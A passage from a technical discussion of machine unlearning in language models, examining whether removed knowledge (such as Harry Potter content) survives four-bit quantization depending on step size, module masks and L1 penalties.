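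The size of the changes matters too. In another run, raising the step size by 40% cut the recovery from 26.3 points to 7.4, although almost all the changed weights were still close to zero. This supports the idea that larger changes survive better, but none of these experiments compared a few large changes with many small ones of the same total size.

Zhang and colleagues propose combining larger steps with a mask that limits training to whole modules, such as attention heads, selected by their gradients on the forget set. This lowered the *Harry Potter* score for NPO after four-bit rounding from 66 to 0. The main comparison changes the mask and the step size together, but the step size is probably essential, because Yuan and Yuan found that with the usual small step, 92% of the weights inside the mask did not change. Large steps also carry risks. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method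 to gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

None of these experiments used an L1 penalty, so we can only infer what they imply for L1 methods. A penalty on weight changes shrinks the changes it allows and does not keep them away from weights close to zero. The edits should therefore survive rounding only if the remaining changes are large or fall on larger weights.

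A weak L1 penalty may do worse if the network is later rounded to four bits. Without momentum, the settings used on image classifiers set only weights smaller than about 0.009 to zero. If the rounding step were 0.02, rounding would set every weight smaller than 0.01 to zero even without the penalty. Clearing those weights first therefore could not remove a feature that the original network still had after rounding.
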